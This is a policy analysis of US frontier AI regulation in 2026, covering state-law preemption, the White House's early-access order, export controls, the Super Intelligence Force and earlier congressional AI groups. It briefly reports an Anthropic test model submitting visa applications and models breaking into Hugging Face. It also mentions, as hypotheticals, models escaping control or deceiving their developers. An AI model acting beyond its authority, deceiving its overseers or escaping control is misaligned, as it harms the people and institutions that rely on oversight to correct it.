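A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere. It cannot easily build a separate version for California, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for the whole country, including people who have no vote there. The harm from a cyberattack on the banking system or a model that escapes its developer's control would also cross state lines. These are good reasons to want a federal law on frontier models, whatever one thinks of the White House's motives.

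The more familiar argument for preemption is that complying with different state laws is costly. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and caucus member, backed the July bill because it offered "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards, instead of a fifty-state patchwork", as quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Under differing state laws, a company responding to an incident would have to compare several definitions and deadlines while its staff were still trying to contain the model.

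However, preemption would save companies little on incident reporting. The frontier laws apply to very few companies, the largest of which spend billions of dollars on AI, and another short form costs them almost nothing. The argument for preemption is stronger for a law such as AB 2013, which has no size threshold and applies to start-ups and volunteer open-source projects as well as to OpenAI. It would also be stronger if states began to require incompatible safety tests, but so far the three frontier laws are too similar for that.

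A federal bill may also need to override state laws to win enough Republican votes and the president's signature. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat in the caucus, called the July bill imperfect but said Congress needs one "that can actually pass this Congress and get signed into law". Republican leaders want preemption for its own sake. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, described overriding "bad local policies" as really important, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). AI companies also have less reason to support a federal law if it only adds to the state ones. A federal duty that covers every developer in the country could be worth the loss of state laws.

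### The case for leaving states free to act

The Democrats who signed the November 2025 letter argued that states should not have to give up rules that work when Congress has nothing to replace them. A year later, Congress still has not passed a general AI safety law. States can also respond faster. The signers cited Utah, which passed a law in 2024 requiring some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI and updated it the following year to address mental health chatbots.

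Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called the June override a "generational mistake". He said it would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling that no state could exceed. The draft's treatment of watermarks supports his view. California requires large companies to use watermarking, and the draft would have replaced that requirement with voluntary standards from a federal agency.

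Other critics overstated their case. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft would give up present and future state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection and get "nothing in return". According to Trahan's office, the draft would have preserved generally applicable laws on civil rights, consumer privacy and child sexual abuse, along with state rules on the use of AI. It would also have imposed federal duties on frontier developers. Haworth's warning is more plausible for future laws, because a state law on how companies train chatbots for children might have counted as regulating development.

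California might gain from the trade on incident reporting, because the FRONTIER Act requires faster and broader reporting than SB 53 does. But California would give up the power to change the rule, and the reports would go to a new federal office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill establishes the new Under Secretary for AI Security in a single line of its definitions. That official would have 180 days to write the main regulations. If the override took effect at once, California would stop receiving reports before the federal government was ready to use them.

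In return for preempting state laws, the June draft would have strengthened the federal regulator by authorising $100 million a year for CAISI, whose current appropriation is $15 million. The July bill would take less power from the states but provides no money for the office that would take over their work.

Both versions would let state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules, so a passive administration could not simply ignore them. Trahan's office described the result as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers". The part of the July bill on independent evaluators leaves a gap in this protection. Under the text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a state attorney general can sue one of the largest developers over a violation, but a court must pause the state's case if the US Attorney General brings one over the same violation. In principle, a federal official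 who wanted to go easy on a company could take over the case and pursue it half-heartedly, a risk that would not arise if the state were enforcing its own law.

### Where caucus members stand

The November 2025 letter is the clearest record of members' positions. Of the caucus's 21 Democrats, 13 signed it: Yassamin Ansari, Don Beyer, Greg Casar, Yvette Clarke, Bill Foster, Valerie Foushee, Sara Jacobs, Ro Khanna, Ted Lieu, Doris Matsui, April McClain Delaney, Brad Sherman and Trahan. They opposed a moratorium that came without "any meaningful federal alternative". A signer could still accept an override of state laws as part of a serious federal law, as Trahan did about six months later.

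Trahan signed the letter, proposed a three-year freeze in June, narrowed the override in July and dropped it for stricter state laws in November. The pressure came mainly from her own side. Americans for Responsible Innovation advertised against the override in Massachusetts, her home state. On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove it from the draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The election probably made the November change easier, since a party about to control the House has less need to compromise on state law.

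Lieu, Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, who lead the House Democrats' AI commission, rejected the June draft the day it came out. They said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for talks. Lieu stressed that the commission spoke only for itself, and he agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent. He and Sam Liccardo, another California Democrat in the caucus, had already objected to the draft's terms on state law, according to *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws*, a June news report. Gottheimer had not signed the 2025 letter, so his objection to the draft is weaker evidence of his view on preemption itself.

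Casar has probably gone furthest in opposing an override. He chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats, which surveyed its members and found a supermajority against putting an override in the defence bill. Peters and Subramanyam are the least opposed of the Democrats. Neither signed the 2025 letter, and both sponsored the July bill, which contains an override. George Whitesides, a co-chair of the AI caucus, did not sign the letter either and has not sponsored any of these bills.

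All eight Republicans in the caucus voted for the House budget bill in May 2025, when it still contained the ten-year moratorium. That vote is poor evidence of their views on AI, because the bill was mainly about taxes and spending and nearly every House Republican supported it. Obernolte's own bills are much better evidence of his views. He has twice proposed to override state laws on developers, and he described the June draft as a step towards "a clear federal framework". But he has accepted limits on the override that the White House framework did not contain.

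Celeste Maloy of Utah has taken the opposite position by sponsoring the SAFE AI Act draft, which she presented as leaving Utah free to set its own safeguards. Mike Kennedy and Blake Moore, her fellow Utah Republicans, have not sponsored any of the bills compared here. They may be easier than most Republicans to persuade to support a federal floor, because their state has an AI law to defend and a floor would suit conservatives who believe in states' rights. But Utah's law mostly concerns businesses that use AI, so the July override would hardly affect it, and they could support the override too.

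The caucus can avoid the question of preemption for a while. Obernolte and Lieu disagreed over the June draft, but both signed the September letter to House leaders. When Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced the letter, it listed oversight, security and transparency as the goals and left out state law. That was sensible for a letter, but a bill has to settle preemption, even if only by omitting it and leaving the courts to decide which state laws survive.

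### The compromises so far

The three-year limit in the June draft was the first attempt at a compromise, and it satisfied almost nobody. The Democratic commission turned the draft down, and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of trade unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed its override of state laws. Scalise liked the idea of preemption but said he would look for a bill from the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, rather than from Obernolte. The White House was also sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A three-year freeze is long in a field where the best models change every few months, but it gives companies no lasting certainty.

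Limiting preemption by subject worked better. The legal research group LawAI had called the June draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft but backed the July bill. It changed its position because the new preemption clause covered only the catastrophic risks that the federal rules addressed, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

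The support had limits. In September Public Knowledge joined the coalition that asked Senate leaders for a strong federal floor. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the coalition wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, also signed. The letter shows that even supporters of the narrow override would prefer to do without it, though a group can reasonably call a bill the best available and still ask for a better one.

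Some of the July bill's supporters suggested delaying preemption. One, quoted in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, wanted to make sure that "state laws are not preempted until their federal replacements are ready". This would fix the worst practical problem with the July text. In the San Francisco example, the company would keep reporting to California until the Commerce Department had an office, a form and staff to read the reports. Companies would still eventually get a single standard, and they would have a reason to help the federal office get started.

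Trahan's floor goes further than that, and no Republican has joined her revised bill. Maloy, who supports the SAFE AI Act draft, is the only Republican so far to put her name to a bill with a floor. If Obernolte will not accept one, the most obvious compromise between him and Trahan is a narrow override that takes effect only once a federal replacement is working. Trahan would have to defend that concession to colleagues who have just won a majority without making it.

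## The White House: opposition to legislation, and controls of its own

Smalley's report on the caucus launch described the White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI, which is largely true of its attitude to safety legislation. But in 2026 the administration also arranged to see advanced models before their release, made Anthropic withdraw two models, and agreed dates with six companies for hiring outside safety auditors, all without a new law. The caucus is asking Congress to regulate an industry that the executive branch already partly controls, on terms that the public has mostly not seen.

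### The president's case against new laws

On 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning about superintelligence, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax. He also made practical arguments, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, and complained that Google wanted to build a large plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States.

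Company leaders who ask for regulation presumably do not expect it to ruin them. They may expect it to hurt smaller competitors. That is a fair worry about safety rules in general, but the July FRONTIER Act puts most of its duties on companies with large revenues and budgets. The argument about China deserves more weight. If an American regulator held back a model for months, customers might turn to a Chinese one, and the United States could lose some of its military advantage. The same risks arise when the president's own officials delay a model, as they have done.

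In another comment that day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added, as quoted by Roll Call, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" This is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax, because it implies that AI companies do need controlling and that the president can do it without Congress.

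On 29 September, Trump and the heads of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

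The White House does not oppose all legislation. In its March framework, it asked Congress for a law that would override many state rules. After the accord, it was considering whether to turn the agreement into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. An agency can write binding rules only where Congress has given it the power, so a serious attempt might well need legislation.

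### The June order on early access to models

Trump set out the administration's approach in an executive order on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. "We refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", he wrote in its opening section. He then told agencies to design a voluntary review of advanced models, which has three parts:

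1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of classified tests of hacking ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

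The 30 days come before this limited release. A developer that planned to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 March 2027, for example, could give the government access from 30 January. The public may have to wait longer, because the order does not limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves.

The order's test for a covered model concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developer would not qualify. The order overlaps at least partly with two of the three dangers the caucus named at its launch, misuse and national security, but it does not address the third, loss of control.

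The law firm Skadden notes in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the Biden White House had already obtained voluntary commitments in 2023 from leading developers to test their models, although Trump's order draws a sharp contrast with Biden's approach.

Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the framework and that smaller AI developers were unhappy about it.

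The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This is part of the criminal power Trump had in mind, but it may not cover an incident like the July breach, because the main federal law on computer crime generally requires intent.

### Export controls on Anthropic and the limits on GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6. A version of that model was among those that later broke into Hugging Face. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses both cases in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October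 2026).

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad, or shares technology with foreign nationals inside the United States. A company that runs a public AI service has users in many countries and often cannot tell which users are foreign nationals. If a rule restricts foreigners' access to a model, the company's only safe course may be to switch the model off for everyone, including Americans.

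Anthropic had to comply with an order, while OpenAI formally had a choice. But OpenAI had good reason to agree to the government's request, because the government had recently forced a competitor's models off the market. OpenAI may also have had its own safety reasons for a limited release, so its agreement alone does not prove that it was pressured.

### The SI Force and its audit deadline

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, the administration's task force on AI, on 4 October to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The name follows an order of 29 September, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

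Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence (SI) Force. The three vice chairs include Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, and the members include Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Five days earlier, Trump had talked of a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). It is unclear whether the SI Force replaces that board.

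Its powers are also unclear. Trump did not specify them, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Only a statute can give a task force the power to fine a company or ban a model. But the companies know that its members run agencies with such powers.

The SI Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk, which Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists:

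- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability".

The last of these comes closer to the caucus's concern about loss of control than anything in the June order. However, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael took on the job of building a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards).

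The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". The warning was strong, but nobody has spelled out the task force's powers, and federal law does not generally require such reports.

On 3 December, task force officials met the accord's six signatories and agreed dates for their promises. Each company has committed to the following, according to the White House statement reproduced by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

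| What each company has promised | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

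A company only has to sign a contract to meet the audit deadline, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The five commitments don't include publishing the auditor's findings. The auditor will also arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, although that may be sensible if the company wants advice on writing them.

The dates are still an improvement on the September accord, which had none. By New Year anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. A company that has not hired one will have broken a specific promise to the White House, even though the accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The promises cover only the six signatories, which do not include companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

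### The argument that this is licensing

Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, and there is a good case for that description. The government decides which models are powerful enough to need its attention, reviews them before release, and helps decide who may use them first. Officials have other ways to keep a model off the market if its developer won't cooperate, as Anthropic learned in June. A developer would be reckless to spend heavily on launching a model without first getting the government's agreement. Hashim and colleagues take much the same view, writing that Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would formalise the administration's current approach.

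The administration's answer is in section 3(c) of the June order, which says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers can decline to join the framework without breaking any law. The accord is also voluntary. Officials could fairly describe the action against Anthropic as an ordinary use of a power that Congress gave the Commerce Department to protect national security.

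That answer is mostly right legally. The June order does not create a licensing requirement, and a company does not need government approval for every new model. But the disclaimer covers only what that section of the order authorises, so it does not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls, which come from a separate law and involve licences.

"Licensing" may be too generous a word for the present arrangements. A normal licensing system has published criteria, an application process and a decision that a company can rely on. Developers now bear some of the burdens of a licence, but they may do everything officials ask and still not know whether they will face an order the following week.

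### Executive control compared with a statute

A safety statute would give the government clearer legal authority than export controls do. Congress wrote export law mainly to control what leaves the country, and the further officials extend it to what Americans may use at home, the more likely a court is to object. Trump's accord is only "morally binding", so it needs no legal basis, but the government cannot enforce it in court. The July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, defines catastrophic risk and specifies who must find that such a risk is imminent and how long a suspension can last.

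Secrecy is the most common complaint about the administration's approach. On 9 September a group of advocates wrote to Trump in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the review framework "must be public". They also thanked the administration for its efforts on AI safety, so they were not protesting against testing itself. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

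There are good reasons to keep the tests classified, since publishing them could show attackers which weaknesses worry the government and make the tests easier to game. But officials could still publish the procedure, including who makes a decision, how long it should take and what happens when a company disagrees. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the June order, calls more broadly for verifiable evidence in place of faith in institutions.

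Lori Trahan made a similar point at an event in September, saying her bill would place AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it". Under the June order, the NSA decides which models count, and the head of national intelligence chairs the SI Force.

The Commerce Department is also open to influence from the president. In the autumn, CAISI staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report (which gives the centre's name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). The request raised concerns about CAISI's independence. Putting a regulator in Commerce would not by itself prevent such requests, but Congress could set the regulator's reporting lines in law and require it to publish its findings.

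Companies have few ways to challenge the current controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export decisions from the general law under which companies challenge federal agencies in court, leaving mainly constitutional claims. The June order creates no enforceable rights for developers, so a company could not sue if a 30-day review took 60 days. The hearing in the July FRONTIER Act would give companies a better chance to object. Anthropic's experience in June helps explain why its own draft requires a court order first.

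The controls may not outlast Trump's presidency. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's main order on AI on 20 January 2025. The 2023 voluntary commitments did not bind companies in any lasting way. Trump's remark about a strong and smart president can justify relying on him only until his term ends on 20 January 2029. A successor could abandon the controls or use them more harshly, and very little would prevent either.

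A statute lasts until Congress changes it, though officials can neglect it or assign it too few staff. If Trump signed the SAFE AI Act draft on 1 July 2027, its 18-month delay would mean that most of its duties started less than three weeks before he left office, and his successor would do nearly all the enforcing. Members might use this to reassure the White House that the bill would hardly restrict its policy, apart from an emergency power whose use would be optional.

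The executive approach has a large advantage in speed. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, while Congress has yet to pass a general AI safety law. As models improve, officials can also adjust their tests without waiting for a vote. Even on an optimistic timetable for legislation, executive action will probably be the main federal control on frontier models until at least 2028.

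### Common ground and conflict with the caucus

The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act draft would write several of the administration's practices into law.

| Subject | What the administration does now | What the bills would require |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Offers a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities | Government evaluators inside companies (SAFE AI Act draft) |
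| Outside checks | Has six companies' promise to hire an auditor | Yearly audits for large developers and licensed evaluators for the largest (July FRONTIER Act) |
| Incident reports | Warns companies against delay and is building a reporting system | A report within 72 hours (July FRONTIER Act) |
| Stopping a model | Uses export controls or asks the company | Emergency orders with a legal test (both bills) |

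Members could present a bill on any of these subjects as support for what the president has already begun. Senator Josh Hawley presents his own testing bill this way. He told Roll Call that the administration was doing some of this informally, which was good, and that he would like "to put a little more process around it". A bill that only made the accord's promises binding would be the easiest for the White House to accept, but it would be weak unless Congress added deadlines for the audits and a requirement to publish them.

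Legislation could also start with emergency powers. Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu have a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Roll Call. The administration has already forced two models off the market, so it can hardly object to the principle of ordering shutdowns, but it may prefer its existing freedom to a power with conditions attached.

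The sharper conflicts are over rules that would bind the administration as well as the companies. The SAFE AI Act draft would require models to meet government safety standards, let CAISI limit the pace of AI development, and leave stricter state laws in place. Trump has rejected such controls in general terms, and the White House wants to override many of the state laws that the draft would protect. Courts and Congress could also use mandatory standards to hold officials accountable if those officials approved a dangerous model or blocked a safe one for political reasons.

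The caucus's plan for rapid briefings could also cause friction, because the officials who know most about an incident will increasingly work for the SI Force. If companies report to Michael's system and he keeps the reports confidential, the caucus will have to ask both the administration and the companies for information. The administration could readily agree to brief the caucus, since doing so would not commit it to any bill.

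It is unclear whether the White House has responded to the caucus. Trump's posts about a hoax came two months before the launch, so they were not a response to it, and the December deadlines came from an accord that also predated the caucus. The SI Force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, about six weeks into the new Congress. The co-chairs could reasonably invite Clayton to explain the force's conclusions then, and his answer would be a better guide to the White House's attitude than Trump's September posts.

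## What earlier AI groups in Congress achieved

Members of Congress have formed groups to work on AI since 2015. These groups have taught many of their colleagues about the technology and produced plenty of bills. Few of those bills have become law, and the ones that did mostly passed as parts of much larger acts.

| Group | Founded | Members | Main output | Laws it can point to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
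| Congressional AI Caucus (House) | 2015, relaunched in 2017 | 6 Democrats and 1 Republican at the relaunch | Briefings for members and staff | A co-chair's bill passed as part of a 2020 spending act |
| Senate AI Caucus | 2019 | 10 Democrats and 7 Republicans listed | Bills by its members | 15, by its own count |
| House task force on AI | 2024 | 12 Democrats and 12 Republicans | 89 recommendations; support for 14 bills | None clearly traceable to it |
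| House Democrats' AI commission | 2025 | Five leaders; open to all House Democrats | Meetings, a fact-finding trip, a public rejection of one draft bill | None |
| Problem Solvers Caucus's AI working group | Active by September 2026 | The whole caucus has at least 15 Democrats and 12 Republicans | A letter to the president | None, though the whole caucus endorsed a 2025 law on deepfakes |

### The House and Senate AI caucuses

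John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, set up a House AI caucus in 2015 and relaunched it in May 2017 with Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, as co-chair. His office's *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress* lists five other members, all Democrats. (April McClain Delaney, a founding member of the new caucus, is married to Delaney and holds his old seat.) The Congressional AI Caucus now has two co-chairs from each party. It has no official member count because the Committee on House Administration lists only officers and leaves each caucus to keep its own membership list.

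The founders put education first. Their motto was "Educate then Legislate", according to the Office of Rep. Pete Olson's *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*. The caucus had no clear legislative agenda, which Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017) described as rare. Olson saw calming people down as part of the job. In GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*, he said of those who hear about AI and think of Armageddon, "We have to control that fear". The founders of the new caucus think some of the fear is justified.

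The older caucus seems to have done well at educating members and staff. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat who became co-chair after Delaney left the House, said that about 15 members came to a typical meeting and that staff packed the room, even on days when most people were leaving Washington. He said most caucus meetings draw far fewer. Regularly getting 15 members to a briefing on an AI incident would be a good result for the new caucus.

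Legislation came more slowly. In December 2017, Delaney, Olson and three senators introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, which would have set up a federal advisory committee on AI (Office of Sen. Maria Cantwell, *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development*, 2017). The bill did not pass, but Congress created an advisory committee about three years later in a broader act on AI research.

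McNerney had more direct success with the AI in Government Act, which created a centre to help federal agencies adopt AI. He sponsored the House version, and Congress passed it in December 2020 as one title of a large spending act. The Senate AI Caucus also counts the AI in Government Act among its own 15 laws.

The Senate group names five acts as examples, and all five passed inside larger laws, four in the annual defence act for 2021 and one in the spending act. Congress would have passed some version of both anyway. The senators still had to write the AI provisions and persuade the people assembling those acts to include them, but they could have done much of this without a caucus. The count of 15 is therefore better evidence of how active the members were than of what the caucus added.

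### The task force's 89 recommendations

The House task force of 2024 is the most useful comparison, because it had advantages that the new caucus lacks. According to FedScoop's *House leaders announce new, bipartisan AI task force*, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, chose its members together and told them to consult the committees of jurisdiction. Eight of its 24 members have joined the new caucus: Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who led the task force, and Don Beyer, Yvette Clarke, Ben Cline, Bill Foster, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. Cline's service on the task force is the best available clue to why he joined the caucus.

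The task force heard from more than 100 experts. On 17 December 2024 it published a report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). The members adopted the recommendations unanimously, though NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* correctly predicted that Congress would not act on them quickly. Some of the outside experts whose reactions Iyer and Hendrix collected complained that the report contained few meaningful policy recommendations. The members may have accepted a weaker text to reach unanimity, since any one of the 24 could have objected to a stronger one.

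All 24 also endorsed 14 specific bills. Beyer said some got through their committees but none reached a vote of the full House, "for strange but real reasons", according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025). One reason was probably timing, since the report came out only 17 days before the Congress ended and the bills lapsed. Sponsors had reintroduced all 14 by late May 2025, but no committee had taken one up. Beyer blamed competition from the budget.

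There does not seem to be a public tally of what happened to all 89 recommendations. Three of the subjects that the task force's former leaders have pursued since then have fared as follows:

- Computing power for researchers: Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in March 2025. Beyer called it "wildly bipartisan", but it has stalled.
- Help for victims of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings: the DEFIANCE Act would let people sue those who make or share sexual deepfakes of them. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker May 2026* (2026), and it is still waiting in the House.
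- Better ways to test AI: a bill to develop voluntary standards and evaluation tools through the National Institute of Standards and Technology is still in committee.

The testing provisions are in the American Leadership in AI Act, which Lieu and Obernolte introduced on 27 April 2026. It combines more than 20 existing bipartisan proposals, many of them based on the report, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill also covers shared research resources and legal remedies for deepfake victims. Lieu told CNBC that it was "not designed to be controversial" (*AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers*, 2026).

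Even so, the bill has not advanced. The Speaker referred it to seven committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) showed no further action by September. AIP's *American Leadership in AI Act of 2026* (2026) reports one Republican and three Democratic cosponsors. The Republican is probably Obernolte, since House rules allow a bill only one formal sponsor. Most of the other 22 task force members evidently did not sign on to a package built from their own recommendations. Some had left Congress, and others may not have bothered, but the low number suggests that endorsing a recommendation does little to commit members to later action.

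The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, is not clearly an achievement of the task force. The Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026), which covers a selection of bills, lists it as the only one enacted. Senator Ted Cruz introduced it in June 2024, six months before the task force's report. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. It was presumably not among the task force's 14 bills, because Beyer said eight days after the signing that none of those had moved.

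The task force expired with the Congress that created it. By May 2025 members of both parties were urging Johnson to set up a successor, but he did not. A caucus has the advantage that it doesn't need the Speaker's permission to continue. However, the task force had the support of both parties' leaders and equal numbers of members from each party, and still none of its 14 bills got a floor vote. The new caucus starts with less support from the leadership and wants to pass laws that would require much more of AI companies.

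### The Democratic commission and the Problem Solvers' letter

In December 2025 Jeffries said that Republicans had "abandoned" the bipartisan task force and announced the Democratic commission in its place. The commission's leadership includes its three co-chairs (Lieu, Foushee and Josh Gottheimer), Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, and all House Democrats may take part (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, 2025). It is supposed to hold regular briefings with industry, academics and civil society groups (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

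The co-chairs had their first meeting with Jeffries on 8 January 2026. The same day, 11 advocacy groups complained that the co-chairs were too close to the technology industry, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). In May the co-chairs spent two days in the San Francisco Bay Area meeting researchers, labour experts and others, on what Gottheimer's office called a fact-finding mission (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California’s Bay Area*, 2026). The commission has not produced a law, which is not surprising for a minority-party group in its first year.

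The commission's clearest effect so far was on the Great American AI Act draft, which its co-chairs rejected in June. They wrote that they had "spent months" on their own consultations, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026). Many others had also attacked the draft, so the commission deserves only part of the credit for the narrower bill that followed in July. Still, a group can often weaken a bill more easily than it can pass one. The commission will belong to the majority party in January, and Democratic leaders may then prefer to work through it instead of a bipartisan caucus.

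The Problem Solvers Caucus is a better model of bipartisanship. The National Breast Cancer Coalition's *Problem Solvers Caucus Cosponsor Status* (2026) lists at least 15 Democrats and 12 Republicans, a much closer balance than the new caucus's 21 to 8. The coalition uses the list to track which members have cosponsored a bill it supports, so at least one outside group thinks the caucus is worth lobbying. Gottheimer and Scott Peters belong to both caucuses.

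The Problem Solvers Caucus's working group on AI made its most visible contribution in the letter of 24 September 2026, which the caucus's two co-chairs, Tom Suozzi of New York and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, also signed. According to the caucus, the letter urged the administration to coordinate with China on testing and incident reports and to lead international efforts on clear standards for developing advanced AI safely. The letter was sent during Trump's talks with Xi, probably too late to affect them, because officials normally settle the agenda for a presidential meeting in advance. But it put members of both parties on record in favour of incident reporting, which could help when a bill on the subject needs votes.

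### A veterans' housing law and the caucus that endorsed it

The Problem Solvers also work on subjects far from AI, and some of the bills they have endorsed are now law. On Veterans Day 2026, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) included the Housing Unhoused Disabled Veterans Act among these. The act stops certain housing programmes from counting a veteran's disability benefits as income, so disabled veterans are less likely to exceed the income limit for help with rent.

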